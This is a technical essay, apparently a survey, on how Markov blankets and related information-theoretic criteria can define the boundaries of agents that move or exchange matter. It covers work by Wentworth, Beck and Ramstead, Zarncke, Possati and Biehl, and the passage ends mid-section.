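John Wentworth, who studies how high-level descriptions arise from low-level ones, proposed such variables in a comment on Demski's post. He calls a set of nodes that cuts a graph in two a "structural" Markov blanket, and thinks we need a broader notion to describe agents. He would count any variable that makes two groups of variables independent, even if we have to calculate it from the state of the whole world. One example is an animal's skin temperature, which is the temperature at whatever points in space the skin now occupies.

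In the three-cell world, let $X_i$ be the contents of cell $i$ at time 1 and let $K$ be the cell that the agent occupies. The agent's state is then

$$A = X_K = \begin{cases} X_{\text{left}} & \text{if the light was green} \\ X_{\text{right}} & \text{if the light was red.} \end{cases}$$

The definition of $A$ never changes, but it picks out different cells in different histories. In the terms of *Boundaries vs Frames*, Eisenstat's argument concerns lists of objects, and Wentworth's reply replaces these lists with features of the state. The factor $M$ in the earlier factored-set example, which recorded the agent's patch of ground, was also such a feature.

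Demski accepted the reply. He marked his post "no longer endorsed" and later explained that its argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket would have to relate nicely to a causal model.

Wentworth also objected to his own reply, on the grounds that we presumably cannot know which function gives the blanket without already knowing where the agent will be. Demski disagreed, and he seems to be right, since "the height of the tallest person in the room" is well defined even for someone who does not know who is tallest.

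Still, location matters, because skin temperature by itself may not be a blanket. Suppose the agent remembers the colour of the light, and its skin temperature is independent of that colour. Anyone who sees which outer cell is empty can work out where the agent went, and so what it remembers. Given the skin temperature, the outside still provides 1 bit of information about the agent's memory. To remove this dependence, the boundary has to include the skin's location as well as its temperature.

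### Intervening on a moving agent

Demski thought that giving up the link to a causal graph might be a drawback. His post was mainly a response to Critch, whose definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* depends on causal inputs and outputs. A variable chosen only because it produces independence need not have either. It is also unclear what changing such a variable would mean, because an intervention on a causal graph sets particular nodes to particular values, and $X_K$ is not one of the nodes.

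One proposed repair uses *causal abstraction*, the theory of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, compare several definitions. They start with an earlier one that uses two functions. The function $\tau$ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and $\omega$ turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The models agree if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

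$$P_H^{\,\omega(i)} = \tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big).$$

On the left, we translate the intervention and apply it to the high-level model. On the right, we apply the intervention to the low-level model and translate the result. Both must give the same probabilities.

*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives the example of a low-level model with aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg and a high-level model that records only whether someone took aspirin. The high-level model works as long as every dose has the same outcome for any given person.

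Beckers and Halpern also describe an election with 99 voters in three equal groups and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only the vote total of each group and the winner. It agrees with the low-level model if the advertisements are the only things anyone can change. But if someone forces voter 3 to vote in favour, it is unclear which high-level intervention corresponds to this, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters in it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such a change as only a partial intervention on a high-level variable.

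A moving agent makes this problem worse. Heating the left cell at time 1 warms the agent if the light was green and the surrounding air if it was red. The function $\omega$ receives only the intervention, not the state of the world, so it must translate "heat the left cell" the same way in both cases. We would rather start from "warm the agent, wherever it is", but the target of that intervention depends on the state, and Beckers and Halpern define an intervention as setting specified variables to specified values. An experimenter with a heat lamp could easily warm the agent wherever it is, so the definition needs extending.

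*Constructive abstraction*, the form of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern expect to be most useful in practice, does not help. It requires the modeller to sort the low-level variables into separate groups and calculate each high-level variable from its own group. If the high-level model describes both the agent and the ground around it, the left cell would have to belong to one group or the other, and Eisenstat's dilemma arises again. Beckers and Halpern's weaker definitions do not require this sorting, so they are better candidates.

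A modeller could avoid the problem by allowing interventions only on the light. A high-level model in which a green light sends the agent left would then pass the test, but passing means less if the test covers few interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example of a high-level model that passes despite having lost a causal link between two of its variables. If the modeller allows no interventions, the high-level model only has to get the probabilities right. A useful abstraction therefore needs enough interventions to test its causal claims, and each intervention must have a translation.

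### A walker with no leaks

Variables that follow an agent can still have clear causes and effects. To see this with Critch's four kinds of variable, we can join the ends of the row into a ring of three cells, so the agent can keep walking. At each step, its eye records the current light, which is equally likely to be green or red. At the same time, the agent moves one cell left or right, depending on what its eye recorded on the previous step.

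We can treat the light as external, the eye as sensory and the agent's location as active. Every combination of the three is possible, and together they determine what every cell contains, as Critch requires. The agent's next location depends only on its present location and its eye, so infiltration is zero. If we add the agent's memory of its eye's previous recording as an internal variable, exfiltration is zero too, because that memory doesn't affect the light or the eye.

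We could instead treat one fixed cell as the inside, with the eye as its sensory variable whenever the agent is there. The cell is empty two-thirds of the time. When it is empty, the agent is in an adjacent cell and has a 50% chance of entering. An observer of the outside can predict whether it will enter, but an observer of the cell cannot. When the cell is occupied, the agent is sure to leave. Infiltration is therefore $\tfrac23 \times 1 \approx 0.67$ bits per step, all of it information about whether the agent will enter.

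In this example, the light affects the eye and the eye affects the agent's location, so the boundary has the inputs and outputs that Demski feared it might lose. But the example is favourable because the agent alone controls where it goes. If the wind could also push it, infiltration would no longer be zero.

### Coordinates that travel with the agent

Another way to define the variables is to measure everything relative to the agent. Physicists face a similar choice when they describe fluids. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) distinguishes an *Eulerian* description, which records the fluid passing through fixed places, from a *Lagrangian* description, which follows each particle as it moves. The cells in Eisenstat's argument are Eulerian. Lagrangian coordinates could follow a stone, but not an animal for long, because they would stay with each molecule after the animal had breathed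 it out. An agent that replaces its matter needs coordinates attached to its overall pattern.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead define a moving boundary for a flame burning along a fuse. The boundary is the point $y_b(t)$ that separates burned fuse from unburned, and the temperature there must equal the ignition temperature. We can then describe any place $x$ by its position relative to the flame, $x - y_b(t)$. The matter at the boundary changes continually, but the definition stays the same. Beck and Ramstead argue that Markov blankets need not be static or tied to matter, and that critics who think blankets cannot describe flames wrongly assume they must be.

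The flame example resolves part of the worry about who chooses the function, because the chemistry of the fuse determines the ignition temperature. But the flame is an unusually easy case, since no single temperature separates an animal's skin from everything else. Even for flames, the temperature condition is not always enough to pick out one of them. A fuse lit at both ends has two boundaries at that temperature, and the condition does not distinguish one flame from the other.

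Coordinates centred on an agent also change what its actions appear to do. If $X_i$ is the contents of cell $i$ and $K$ is the agent's position, the contents of the cell $j$ steps ahead are

$$\tilde{X}_j = X_{K+j}.$$

If we record positions relative to the agent, one step forward changes the position of every object in the landscape. A tree three cells ahead, for example, is now two cells ahead. Friston's four equations permit this, since active variables may influence external ones. But relative positions alone don't distinguish an agent walking through a landscape from one dragging the landscape past itself, so we also need to record the agent's location.

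### Choosing the functions

If any function of the world's state can serve as a blanket, blankets are too easy to find. Any system then has one, even an arbitrary one such as half a grasshopper. A variable that copies the system's entire internal state always qualifies, because once the copy is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside.

Wentworth's earlier essay *Pointing to a Flower* suggests a way to choose a boundary. He imagines a simulation of a garden that tracks every molecule. A user marks a flower at the start, and a program has to keep track of it. The program can't follow the original molecules, because the flower replaces most of them, or watch the original region, because the flower may move. Wentworth proposes summarizing everything the inside of each possible boundary reveals about distant things, and choosing the boundary whose summary contains the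 least information. If a boundary doesn't follow the flower, the flower starts inside it and ends up outside. The summary then has to describe the arrangement of the flower's cells in detail, because that arrangement stays mostly the same after the flower leaves the boundary.

We can try this rule in the original three-cell world. Suppose the agent carries a random pattern of 20 bits that never changes, and the light counts as distant.

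| What counts as the inside | Average summary needed |
|---|---|
| The middle cell at both times | 20 bits |
| The middle cell, then the left cell | 11 bits |
| The middle cell, then both outer cells | 1 bit |
| The agent's state and location, wherever it is | 1 bit |

In the first case, the whole pattern ends up outside. In the second, it ends up outside half the time, which accounts for 10 bits. The summary needs another bit to record whether the pattern ended up outside. In the last two cases, only the agent's location matters, because it reveals the colour of the light.

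Wentworth's rule rules out the first two choices but cannot distinguish between the agent alone and the agent with an empty cell. It would favour the agent alone if the ground had lasting marks of its own, because a boundary that included the outer cells would then take in some marks that had started outside. Wentworth also penalises complicated boundaries, to exclude one that traces every particle the flower touches. He says he has not fully formalised the proposal, and suggests testing it on a wave, which moves while its particles change. The rule also depends on what the user first marks out. A petal can satisfy it as well as a flower can, so the rule can follow an object that someone has picked out but does not determine which objects are agents.

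### Which version survives?

Eisenstat is right that if an agent's path is uncertain, no list of places and times chosen in advance contains all of the agent and nothing else. But the broader claim that Markov blankets cannot represent a moving agent's boundary is false if the variables can be functions of the world's state.

Wentworth's reply does not fully answer another objection in Demski's original post. Demski allowed that a modeller could include a node for the agent at each moment, wherever it went, but objected that such a modeller would no longer need a Markov blanket to find the agent. The same objection applies to functions such as $X_K$, since calculating $K$ already requires a way to recognise the agent. A test of conditional independence can show that a proposed rule for recognising the agent is bad, but the modeller must get the rule from another source, such as a physical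 condition like the ignition temperature or an algorithm that learns changing labels from data.

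## How can a boundary be found when its parts keep changing?

One approach is to have an algorithm learn from data which parts of the world make up a boundary at each moment. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead of Noumenal Labs describe such an algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. It takes a record of many small elements, such as points along a burning fuse, and labels each one at each moment as environment, boundary or object. Researchers don't have to mark the object first, but they do have to choose what to measure and how many objects to look for. Gunnar Zarncke, who founded the AI alignment non-profit Aintelope, has proposed a simpler method that groups variables by the information they share.

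### Objects of the same type

Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary's path, meaning the probability of each course its boundary variables could take over time. Because an object affects its environment only through its boundary, two objects whose boundaries behave the same way have the same effects, whatever is inside them. A mechanical thermostat and an electronic one belong to the same type if they switch a heater on and off in the same way.

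These statistics include the object's policy. If the boundary consists of active variables $a$ and sensory variables $o$, the probabilities of its paths determine

$$p(a_t \mid o_{<t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(o_t \mid a_{<t}).$$

The left-hand expression describes how the object responds to what it has sensed, and the right-hand one describes how the environment responds to what the object has done. An object's type therefore depends partly on its environment, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. If someone moves a thermostat from a draughty house to a well-insulated one, it keeps its policy, but its boundary follows different paths, so strictly speaking it changes type.

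Beck and Ramstead also define a weaker kind of equivalence, in which two boundaries share only their stationary distribution. A lamp that switches every second and a lamp that switches every hour are both lit half the time, so they are weakly equivalent, but their paths differ.

Neither definition requires a boundary to keep the same members. A cell's membrane is a closed surface that exchanges matter with its surroundings, but its statistics stay steady as long as the cell regulates itself. A rigid body's surface can move but not change shape. Beck and Ramstead suggest classifying objects by the shape, motion and statistics of their boundaries.

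### The least committed paths

Beck and Ramstead use *maximum caliber*, a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, to work out how a system must behave for a particular boundary to exist. The principle selects the probability distribution over paths that meets given constraints and otherwise stays as close as possible to a starting distribution, which represents what we already know about the system's physics.

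Suppose a walker takes two steps, each to the left or right, and we start by giving all four paths equal probability. We then learn that the average number of steps to the right is 1.5. One distribution that fits gives 75% to two steps right and 25% to two steps left, but it also assumes, without evidence, that the steps always match. Maximum caliber gives each step a 75% probability of going right, independently of the other. This distribution is 0.38 bits away from the starting one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whereas the distribution with matching steps is 1.19 bits away.

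In general, if $p$ is the starting distribution and the constraint fixes the average of some quantity $f$ at every moment, the result is

$$q(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(\text{path})\,\exp\left(-\int \lambda(t)\,f\,dt\right).$$

The number $\lambda(t)$ takes whatever value makes the constraint hold at time $t$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an object, Beck and Ramstead apply the constraints only to the boundary, which can move.

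For the flame on a fuse, the constraint is that the moving boundary point $y_b(t)$ stays at the ignition temperature. The starting distribution favours paths in which heat spreads along the fuse and escapes into the air. The most probable temperature $T$ at each place $y$ then obeys

$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial t} - \frac{\partial^2}{\partial y^2} + h\right)T = K(t)\,\delta\big(y - y_b(t)\big),$$

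where $h$ is the rate of cooling and $K$ is proportional to $\lambda$. The right-hand side is a source of heat located exactly at the boundary. For a flame that moves at a constant speed $c$ and ignites at temperature $\theta$, solving the equation gives $K = \theta\sqrt{c^2 + 4h}$. If the fuse loses no heat, a flame that moves twice as fast needs twice as much heat. If it does lose heat, even a motionless flame needs a supply of $2\theta\sqrt{h}$.

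The calculation shows how much energy must enter at the boundary to sustain the flame. It does not explain why burning supplies that energy, because the modeller assumed the ignition temperature and the existence of the flame.

### More blankets than objects

Maximum caliber describes an object that someone has already picked out. Markov blankets cannot pick out the object, because there are far too many of them. In a row of points where each point's next state depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbours, the blanket of a single point at a single moment has ten members: three direct causes one step earlier, three direct effects one step later, and four other causes of those effects. Every point has such a blanket at every moment, whether or not it belongs to anything we would call an object.

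The number of possible divisions grows rapidly with the number of points. If the only rule is that object and environment never touch, there are more than $10^{76}$ ways to divide a row of 200 points into environment, boundary and object at one moment.

Much of the literature on the free energy principle narrows the choice of boundary by requiring the object and its blanket each to keep the same elements at all times. Beck and Ramstead argue that this rule is too strict in some cases and too loose in others. It excludes a flame, because a flame passes from one part of the fuse to the next, but it admits any connected piece of fuse, even one that nothing distinguishes from the rest.

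Beck and Ramstead also remark, in a caption, that the intersection of any two blankets is itself a blanket, which would allow blankets made of separate pieces. A sceptical reader replied with a grid of nine variables:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} a & \rightarrow & b & \rightarrow & c \\ \downarrow & & \downarrow & & \downarrow \\ d & \rightarrow & e & \rightarrow & f \\ \downarrow & & \downarrow & & \downarrow \\ g & \rightarrow & h & \rightarrow & i \end{array}$$

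By Pearl's rule, the blanket of $a$ is $\{b, d\}$ and the blanket of $c$ is $\{b, e, f\}$, so they share only $b$. Knowing $b$ makes $a$ and $c$ independent of each other but does not separate either from the rest of the grid, since $a$ still affects $d$ and $c$ still affects $f$. Arrows connect all eight remaining variables, so $b$ cannot in general divide them into two independent groups. The remark is therefore false as it stands.

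The union of the two blankets, which contains $b$, $d$, $e$ and $f$, separates $a$ and $c$ from $g$, $h$ and $i$, while the intersection does not. If $a$ and $c$ were far apart, the union would consist of separate pieces, as Beck and Ramstead wanted. The error does not affect their algorithm, which never takes intersections.

To choose among so many blankets, Beck and Ramstead add a preference for simplicity. A good set of labels lets a few variables describe the whole system. Their example is a proton, which has many constituents. Someone who knows that a particle is a proton can predict how it will interact with other things without considering what goes on inside it. Beck and Ramstead claim only that such labels help with prediction and data compression, not that the labels have any metaphysical significance.

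Beck and Ramstead's algorithm reduces the surprise of an observer who is deciding what to call an object, whereas the free energy principle usually treats minimising surprise as something that objects do.

### Learning the labels

The algorithm describes the whole system using three groups of hidden variables, which nobody measures directly: $e$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the object. Each group summarises many elements, much as a room's temperature summarises the motion of its air molecules. The hidden variables change from one time step to the next according to a linear rule, here without its constant terms:

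$$\begin{pmatrix} e_{t+1} \\ b_{t+1} \\ z_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{ee} & A_{eb} & 0 \\ A_{be} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e_t \\ b_t \\ z_t \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise}.$$

The two zeros prevent the environment and the object from affecting each other directly. Beck and Ramstead claim that the two sides therefore follow independent paths once we know the path of the boundary. This does not follow in general, because a boundary variable in their model can respond to both sides, like the middle room in the row of three. The algorithm therefore guarantees only that there is no direct coupling, which is not enough for a perfect blanket.

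Each element $i$ also has a label $\omega_i(t)$ at each time, which determines which hidden variables account for its measurements $y_i(t)$:

$$y_i(t) = C_{\omega_i(t)}\,x_t + d_{\omega_i(t)} + \text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ stands for all the hidden variables together. If the label is "object", the matrix $C$ has zeros for the environment and boundary variables, so only $z$ contributes. The other labels work in the same way. A label can have several *roles*, each with its own matrix. Burned and unburned fuse, for instance, give very different measurements, but both belong to the environment. According to *pyDMBD*, the documentation of the code, using several roles gives more sensible results, especially for travelling waves.

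An element's label can change over time, but not directly between environment and object. The element must be part of the boundary for at least one time step in between. As a flame passes a point on a fuse, the point's label can change from environment to boundary to object, then back to boundary and finally to environment.

The ban makes the result depend on how often someone takes measurements. If a flame travels farther than the width of its boundary between two measurements, some points go from cold to burning with no recorded moment in between, so the algorithm has to mislabel them.

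The labels would be easy to infer from the hidden variables, and the hidden variables from the labels, but at the start both are unknown. The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Using the current estimate of the hidden variables, it calculates how probable each label is for each element over the whole recording.
2. Using those probabilities, it re-estimates the paths of the hidden variables.
3. It updates the matrices and the probabilities of label changes, then repeats the process.

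Each round aims to raise a score called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO} = \text{average fit to the data} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{estimates} \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

The last term measures how far the estimates have moved from the model's initial assumptions. It favours simpler models by penalising hidden variables and roles that do not improve the fit enough to justify their use. The ELBO is variational free energy with its sign reversed.

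This procedure can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Beck and Ramstead therefore ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem, with 50 passes through the data each time, and showed the run with the highest ELBO.

### A cradle and a fuse

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations. One was Newton's cradle, a desk toy in which five balls hang in a row. If someone lifts the ball at one end and lets go, it strikes the others and stops, and the ball at the far end swings out. In the cradle simulations, zero to three balls started out of position by the same random angle, and every ball also had a small random displacement of its own.

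For comparison, an earlier, static method based on the forces between the balls found one object, centred on the middle ball, however many balls were moving. The dynamic algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. When a ball on the left stopped and a ball on the right swung out, the "object" label passed from one to the other. Only balls in the middle of a collision counted as boundary, so most of the time the boundary contained no balls.

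In the next most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, a moving ball on one side was the environment, and a moving ball on the other side was the object. Beck and Ramstead say that people also see the cradle in these two ways, as a single pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls. The comparison is informal, but it makes sense that both solutions appear, since each describes the same motion compactly. The data do not determine a single correct boundary.

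The fuse is a better test of a boundary that exchanges matter. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and recorded each flame's fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 places and 800 moments. They varied the supply of fuel and oxidiser and the ignition temperature, so some flames moved smoothly, others sped up and slowed down, and some went out. The algorithm could use up to four hidden variables for each of the three groups and 12 roles in all, but it needed only about six hidden variables in total and seven roles.

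In the best solution, the object is the zone where fuel is burning. The boundary lies on both sides of it, with different roles at the front and back of the flame, and the rest of the fuse is environment. The labels travel along the fuse with the flame. When one flame goes out about 120 time units into its recording, the object and its boundary disappear. This result is a counterexample to the view that a method based on Markov blankets must attach the blankets to particular pieces of matter.

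The algorithm sometimes settled on a different division, in which the object is the burned fuse behind the flame and the boundary is the zone where heat is released. Beck and Ramstead call this division less sensible, and it had a lower ELBO. But it closely resembles their theoretical treatment of the flame, which puts the boundary and its heat source between burned and unburned fuse. It is reasonable to treat the flame either as an object or as the boundary between two regions.

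They also found that the environment's hidden variables tracked the flame's position, while the object's hidden variables mainly tracked the heat the flame released. They connect this to research on how environments carry information about the agents in them. A simpler explanation is that the flame's position determines how much of the fuse has burned, and both the burned and unburned parts belong to the environment in this solution.

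### When an object is a phase

The third simulation was the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solution loops around one centre for a while and then switches unpredictably to another. Its only element was a moving point. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" while it passed between them.

With only one element, there is nothing to separate in space, so the labels divide the recording into periods in which the system behaves differently. Beck and Ramstead interpret the boundary as a phase transition. This is useful for analysing the data, but it uses "object" and "environment" for two states of the same thing.

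*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026) more directly addresses this problem of dividing time. Its method searches for periods, or *regimes*, in which different causal graphs connect a fixed list of variables, and uses Markov blankets to predict which regime each moment belongs to. The experiments used synthetic data and measurements from computer systems, with linear relationships and two or three regimes. The method has trouble with moments near a regime change, because information about the blanket is lost there. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm gives such moments a separate label.

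Beck and Ramstead's last simulation was Particle Lenia, in which particles attract or repel each other depending on the distance between them. A disordered soup of particles forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane later grows rotating structures that resemble flagella, and the nucleus tightens. They allowed for 11 objects, each with two hidden variables for its boundary and two for its interior. The algorithm used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus.

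Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane repeatedly changed labels as they moved, so the algorithm could follow an exchange of members between objects. But it treated the simple membrane and the complex one as different objects, although they are the same membrane at different times. This is consistent with defining an object by its boundary's statistics, because the membrane behaves differently once it has flagella. The algorithm can therefore count one developing thing as a series of objects. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes would likewise be two objects, and the labels would not show that one had turned into the other.

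### Labels without a law of motion

In the general version of Beck and Ramstead's model, the probability that an element changes its label depends on the state of the boundary. In the version they ran, they took these probabilities from a fixed table to keep the calculations manageable. The data can still show that a boundary has moved, but the model has no rule for where it will move next.

For example, suppose each permitted change of label has a 10% chance at every step. Without new data, an element now in the object has a 51% chance of being in the object ten steps later and a 34% chance after 50 steps. Eventually the three labels become equally likely for every element, however close it is to the flame. Beck and Ramstead accept that their algorithm does not predict reliably, partly for this reason and partly because the linear rule treats nonlinear effects as noise. They plan to address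 both problems.

They also say their simulations settle the debate over whether the free energy principle can model objects with moving boundaries. The fuse example shows that a flame can be represented using changing labels and a boundary that blocks direct influence, but not that organisms have such boundaries independently of a model. The labels depend on the measurements, the number of objects allowed and the family of models, and the cradle has two good solutions even when all of these are fixed.

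In *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, Possati (2026) makes the observer's purpose an explicit part of the calculation. His version of the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the ELBO if the boundary fails to meet a designer's requirements, such as a comfortable outer temperature for a cup. He tested it on simulated cups, each with 30 points along its height, over 50 time steps.

In one experiment, Possati used the same data from a double-walled cup, with an outer temperature of about 31°C, for two sets of requirements. One set, for an espresso cup, included an outer temperature of 40 to 55°C. The other, for a travel mug, included an outer temperature of 22 to 38°C. In six runs with each set, the most common boundary had three points for the espresso cup and 21 for the travel mug. In another experiment, he gradually raised the target temperature from 25 to 80°C. The boundary had two points for every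 target up to 76°C and 11 points at 80°C.

Possati designed the double-walled example to show how a single boundary could serve two functions, but the boundaries came out different. He attributes this to data that only weakly favoured one division over another. He measures the strength of that preference by the difference between the log probabilities of the best and second-best divisions, ignoring the requirements. For a single-walled tea cup, the difference was about 0.51, which makes the best division only about 1.7 times as probable as the next best. The same measure would also be useful for the cradle, where two divisions compete.

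Possati says his experiments illustrate the theory's consistency and are not an empirical test. They also omit the feature that made the original algorithm dynamic. His program labels each point by comparing the point's average over the whole recording with the averages for environment, boundary and object, so a point keeps the same label throughout. This is reasonable for a cup but would not work for a flame.

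### Clusters of shared information

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, also looks for boundaries in unlabelled data, but his method has no hidden variables. It discards variables that show too little activity and measures how much information the others share. Starting with each variable in its own cluster, it repeatedly merges the most closely related clusters until $N$ remain. If a cluster fails a test for a Markov blanket, the method lowers $N$ and tries again. Once the clusters pass, it sorts the variables in each one into sensory, active and internal.

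The condition that Zarncke gives for a blanket is that, if we know a cluster's present state, its next internal state and the next state of everything outside are independent:

$$p(I_{t+1}, E_{t+1} \mid I_t, S_t, A_t) = p(I_{t+1} \mid I_t, S_t, A_t)\;p(E_{t+1} \mid I_t, S_t, A_t).$$

The program allows a small amount of remaining mutual information, $\varepsilon$, because real boundaries leak. A practical test also needs some tolerance because measurements are noisy and recordings are finite. Zarncke adds that an agent could not learn from its environment if its boundary did not leak, but information can arrive through the senses without a leak in this sense.

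Zarncke's condition can also hold when there is a leak by Critch's measure. Suppose an internal bit always copies an outside coin toss directly. Infiltration is then 1 bit per step, but Zarncke's condition holds perfectly because it compares the internal bit with the next toss, which is independent of the one the bit copied.

Zarncke tried the method on simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment. When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one. Separate clusters for two interacting agents fail the test, so the program reduces the number of clusters until both agents are in the same one. A single cluster always passes because nothing is outside it. A larger $\varepsilon$ would keep more agents separate, but it would also accept clusters that leak because their boundaries are in the wrong place.

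Agents that act alike also merged, even if they did not interact. Zarncke's example is a set of solar panels that all respond to sunlight in the same way. If the sun is equally likely to be bright or dim and two panels copy it exactly, each panel gives 1 bit of information about the other, so the program groups them together. Once the sunlight is known, the panels give no more information about each other, but the program has already merged them. The merged cluster then passes the blanket test, because if two things are each separate from their surroundings, the pair is too. The test can reject a cluster for leaving out part of an agent, but it cannot reject one for containing more than one agent.

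Beck and Ramstead's algorithm has a similar tendency. In the cradle, it always gave the same label to balls that moved together. This makes sense for an algorithm that looks for a simple description, but things that move together can still be separate, like birds turning in a flock.

Zarncke accepts that a fixed set of raw variables cannot follow a moving agent. He proposes looking for blankets among quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, and suggests that Slot Attention, a machine-learning method for separating a scene into objects, might find them. For now, his program classifies each variable once for the whole recording, and he warns that anything that changes during the recording can interfere with the result. Variables that rarely change are also easy to misclassify, so he adjusted his simulated agents to avoid them. If a common cause is missing from the data, the program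 can misplace the boundaries.

Zarncke's method is still in development, and he says it does not yet discover agents in real-world data. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* (2026) describes the project's goal as finding agents inside complex systems without assuming them in advance, partly to give regulators a way to detect them.

A solar panel that passes the blanket test is hardly an agent, so Zarncke also proposes looking for memory inside each cluster. For an internal variable $m$, he would measure how much its value $k$ steps ago reveals about the cluster's next internal state:

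$$\Delta_m(k) = I\big(m_{t-k};\, I_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, I_t \setminus \{m\}\big).$$

The calculation takes the present state of the rest of the cluster as known but leaves out the present value of $m$. A variable that merely changes slowly can therefore look like a memory, because its current value is usually the same as its old one. The program does not yet include this measure.

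## Can a pattern in space and time count as an individual?

Markov blankets and Critch's measure concern what separates a system from its surroundings, but some researchers start with what holds a system together. Martin Biehl looks for patterns whose parts make one another more probable. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute and his colleagues look for systems that carry information from their own past into their future.

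### A glider has no lasting cells

A simple example of a persisting thing without persisting parts comes from the Game of Life. Each cell of the grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A *glider* is a group of five live cells, such as

$$\begin{array}{ccc} \cdot & \bullet & \cdot \\ \cdot & \cdot & \bullet \\ \bullet & \bullet & \bullet \end{array}$$

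After four steps, the glider's shape reappears one cell further down and to the right. After eight steps, the glider contains none of its original live cells. According to *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016), gliders arise from small random arrangements of live cells.

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, uses the glider as a toy model of a living individual. He treats it as a pattern across space and time and analyses how its cells at one step produce its cells at the next. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that he found gliders meet two conditions, closure and having a boundary, that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela set for self-producing systems. But a "block", a square of four live cells that never changes, also meets both, so the conditions do not distinguish active things from inert ones.

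In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer sorts the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those that do not. For example, suppose we add one live cell in line with the bottom row of the glider above, leaving a gap of one dead cell. If the new cell is on the left, it dies at the next step and the glider continues. If it is on the right, it brings two extra cells to life, and after four steps no live cells remain. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul show how to derive the limits of a glider's survival from its organisation instead of imposing them from outside.

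Beer's criterion for individuals is partly informal. Biehl points out that a general version would also have to specify how to treat a pattern that briefly loses its closure or turns into another pattern. He wanted a criterion that applies to any Markov chain, including one with random events.

### Parts that make each other more probable

Biehl defines a *pattern* as a choice of values for some of a system's variables at some times. A glider's flight in the Game of Life is a pattern, but so are the states of any scattered cells at unrelated moments. To pick out the patterns that form a single thing, *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017) requires every part of a pattern to make every other part more probable. The two halves of a soap bubble meet this requirement, but half a bubble and a piece of rock do not.

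Let $x$ be a pattern and $\pi$ a way of dividing it into parts $x_b$. The *specific local integration* of $x$ compares the probability of the whole with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

$$\text{SLI}_\pi(x) = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} p(x_b)}.$$

The *complete local integration* of $x$ is the lowest value that any division into two or more parts gives:

$$\text{CLI}(x) = \min_\pi \text{SLI}_\pi(x).$$

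If it is positive, the pattern is an entity in Biehl's sense.

Suppose that a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and keeps its value until the next step with probability 0.8. The pattern "1, then 1" has a probability of 0.4, and each of its two parts has a probability of 0.5. There is only one way to divide it, so both measures equal

$$\log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.68 \text{ bits}.$$

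The pattern "1, then 0" has a probability of 0.1 and scores about −1.32 bits, so it is not an entity. The same two variables therefore form an entity in some histories and not in others. Mutual information, which averages these scores over all histories, gives a single value of 0.28 bits for the pair.

Taking the minimum over all divisions excludes irrelevant additions. If we add an unrelated coin that landed heads to the pattern "1, then 1", the probability of the whole falls to 0.2. Dividing it into three separate parts still gives 0.68 bits, but splitting off only the coin gives $\log_2 (0.2 / (0.4 \times 0.5)) = 0$, so the enlarged pattern is not an entity.

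### An entity that could have been elsewhere

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani argue in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* that no fixed set of variables can represent an organism that exchanges matter, moves and could have been elsewhere.

A pattern in space and time can count as an individual. The three-cell agent described earlier carries 20 random bits and steps left at a green light and right at a red one. In a green history, the pattern "these bits in the middle cell, then the same bits in the left cell" has a probability of $2^{-21}$. Its parts have probabilities of $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-21}$, so its integration is 20 bits. In a red history, the corresponding pattern ends in the right cell and also has an integration of 20 bits. The pattern "these bits in the middle cell, then an empty left cell" has an integration of zero.

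Biehl's criterion answers Demski's objection better than a variable that follows the agent does, because the criterion needs only the probabilities and no prior way to recognise the agent. But it also accepts other patterns. In the green history, adding the empty right cell to the agent still gives an integration of 1 bit, because the agent can be on the left only if the right cell is empty. Adding the green light also gives an entity with 1 bit. Any surroundings to which an agent responds can be added to it in this way.

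Biehl and his colleagues' main theorem gives these entities a more systematic role. We take a complete history, divide it in every possible way, and group the divisions by their specific local integration. From each group, we keep those divisions that we cannot divide further without raising the score. Every part that contains more than one variable is then an entity. Leaving out cells that are always empty, the green history begins as follows:

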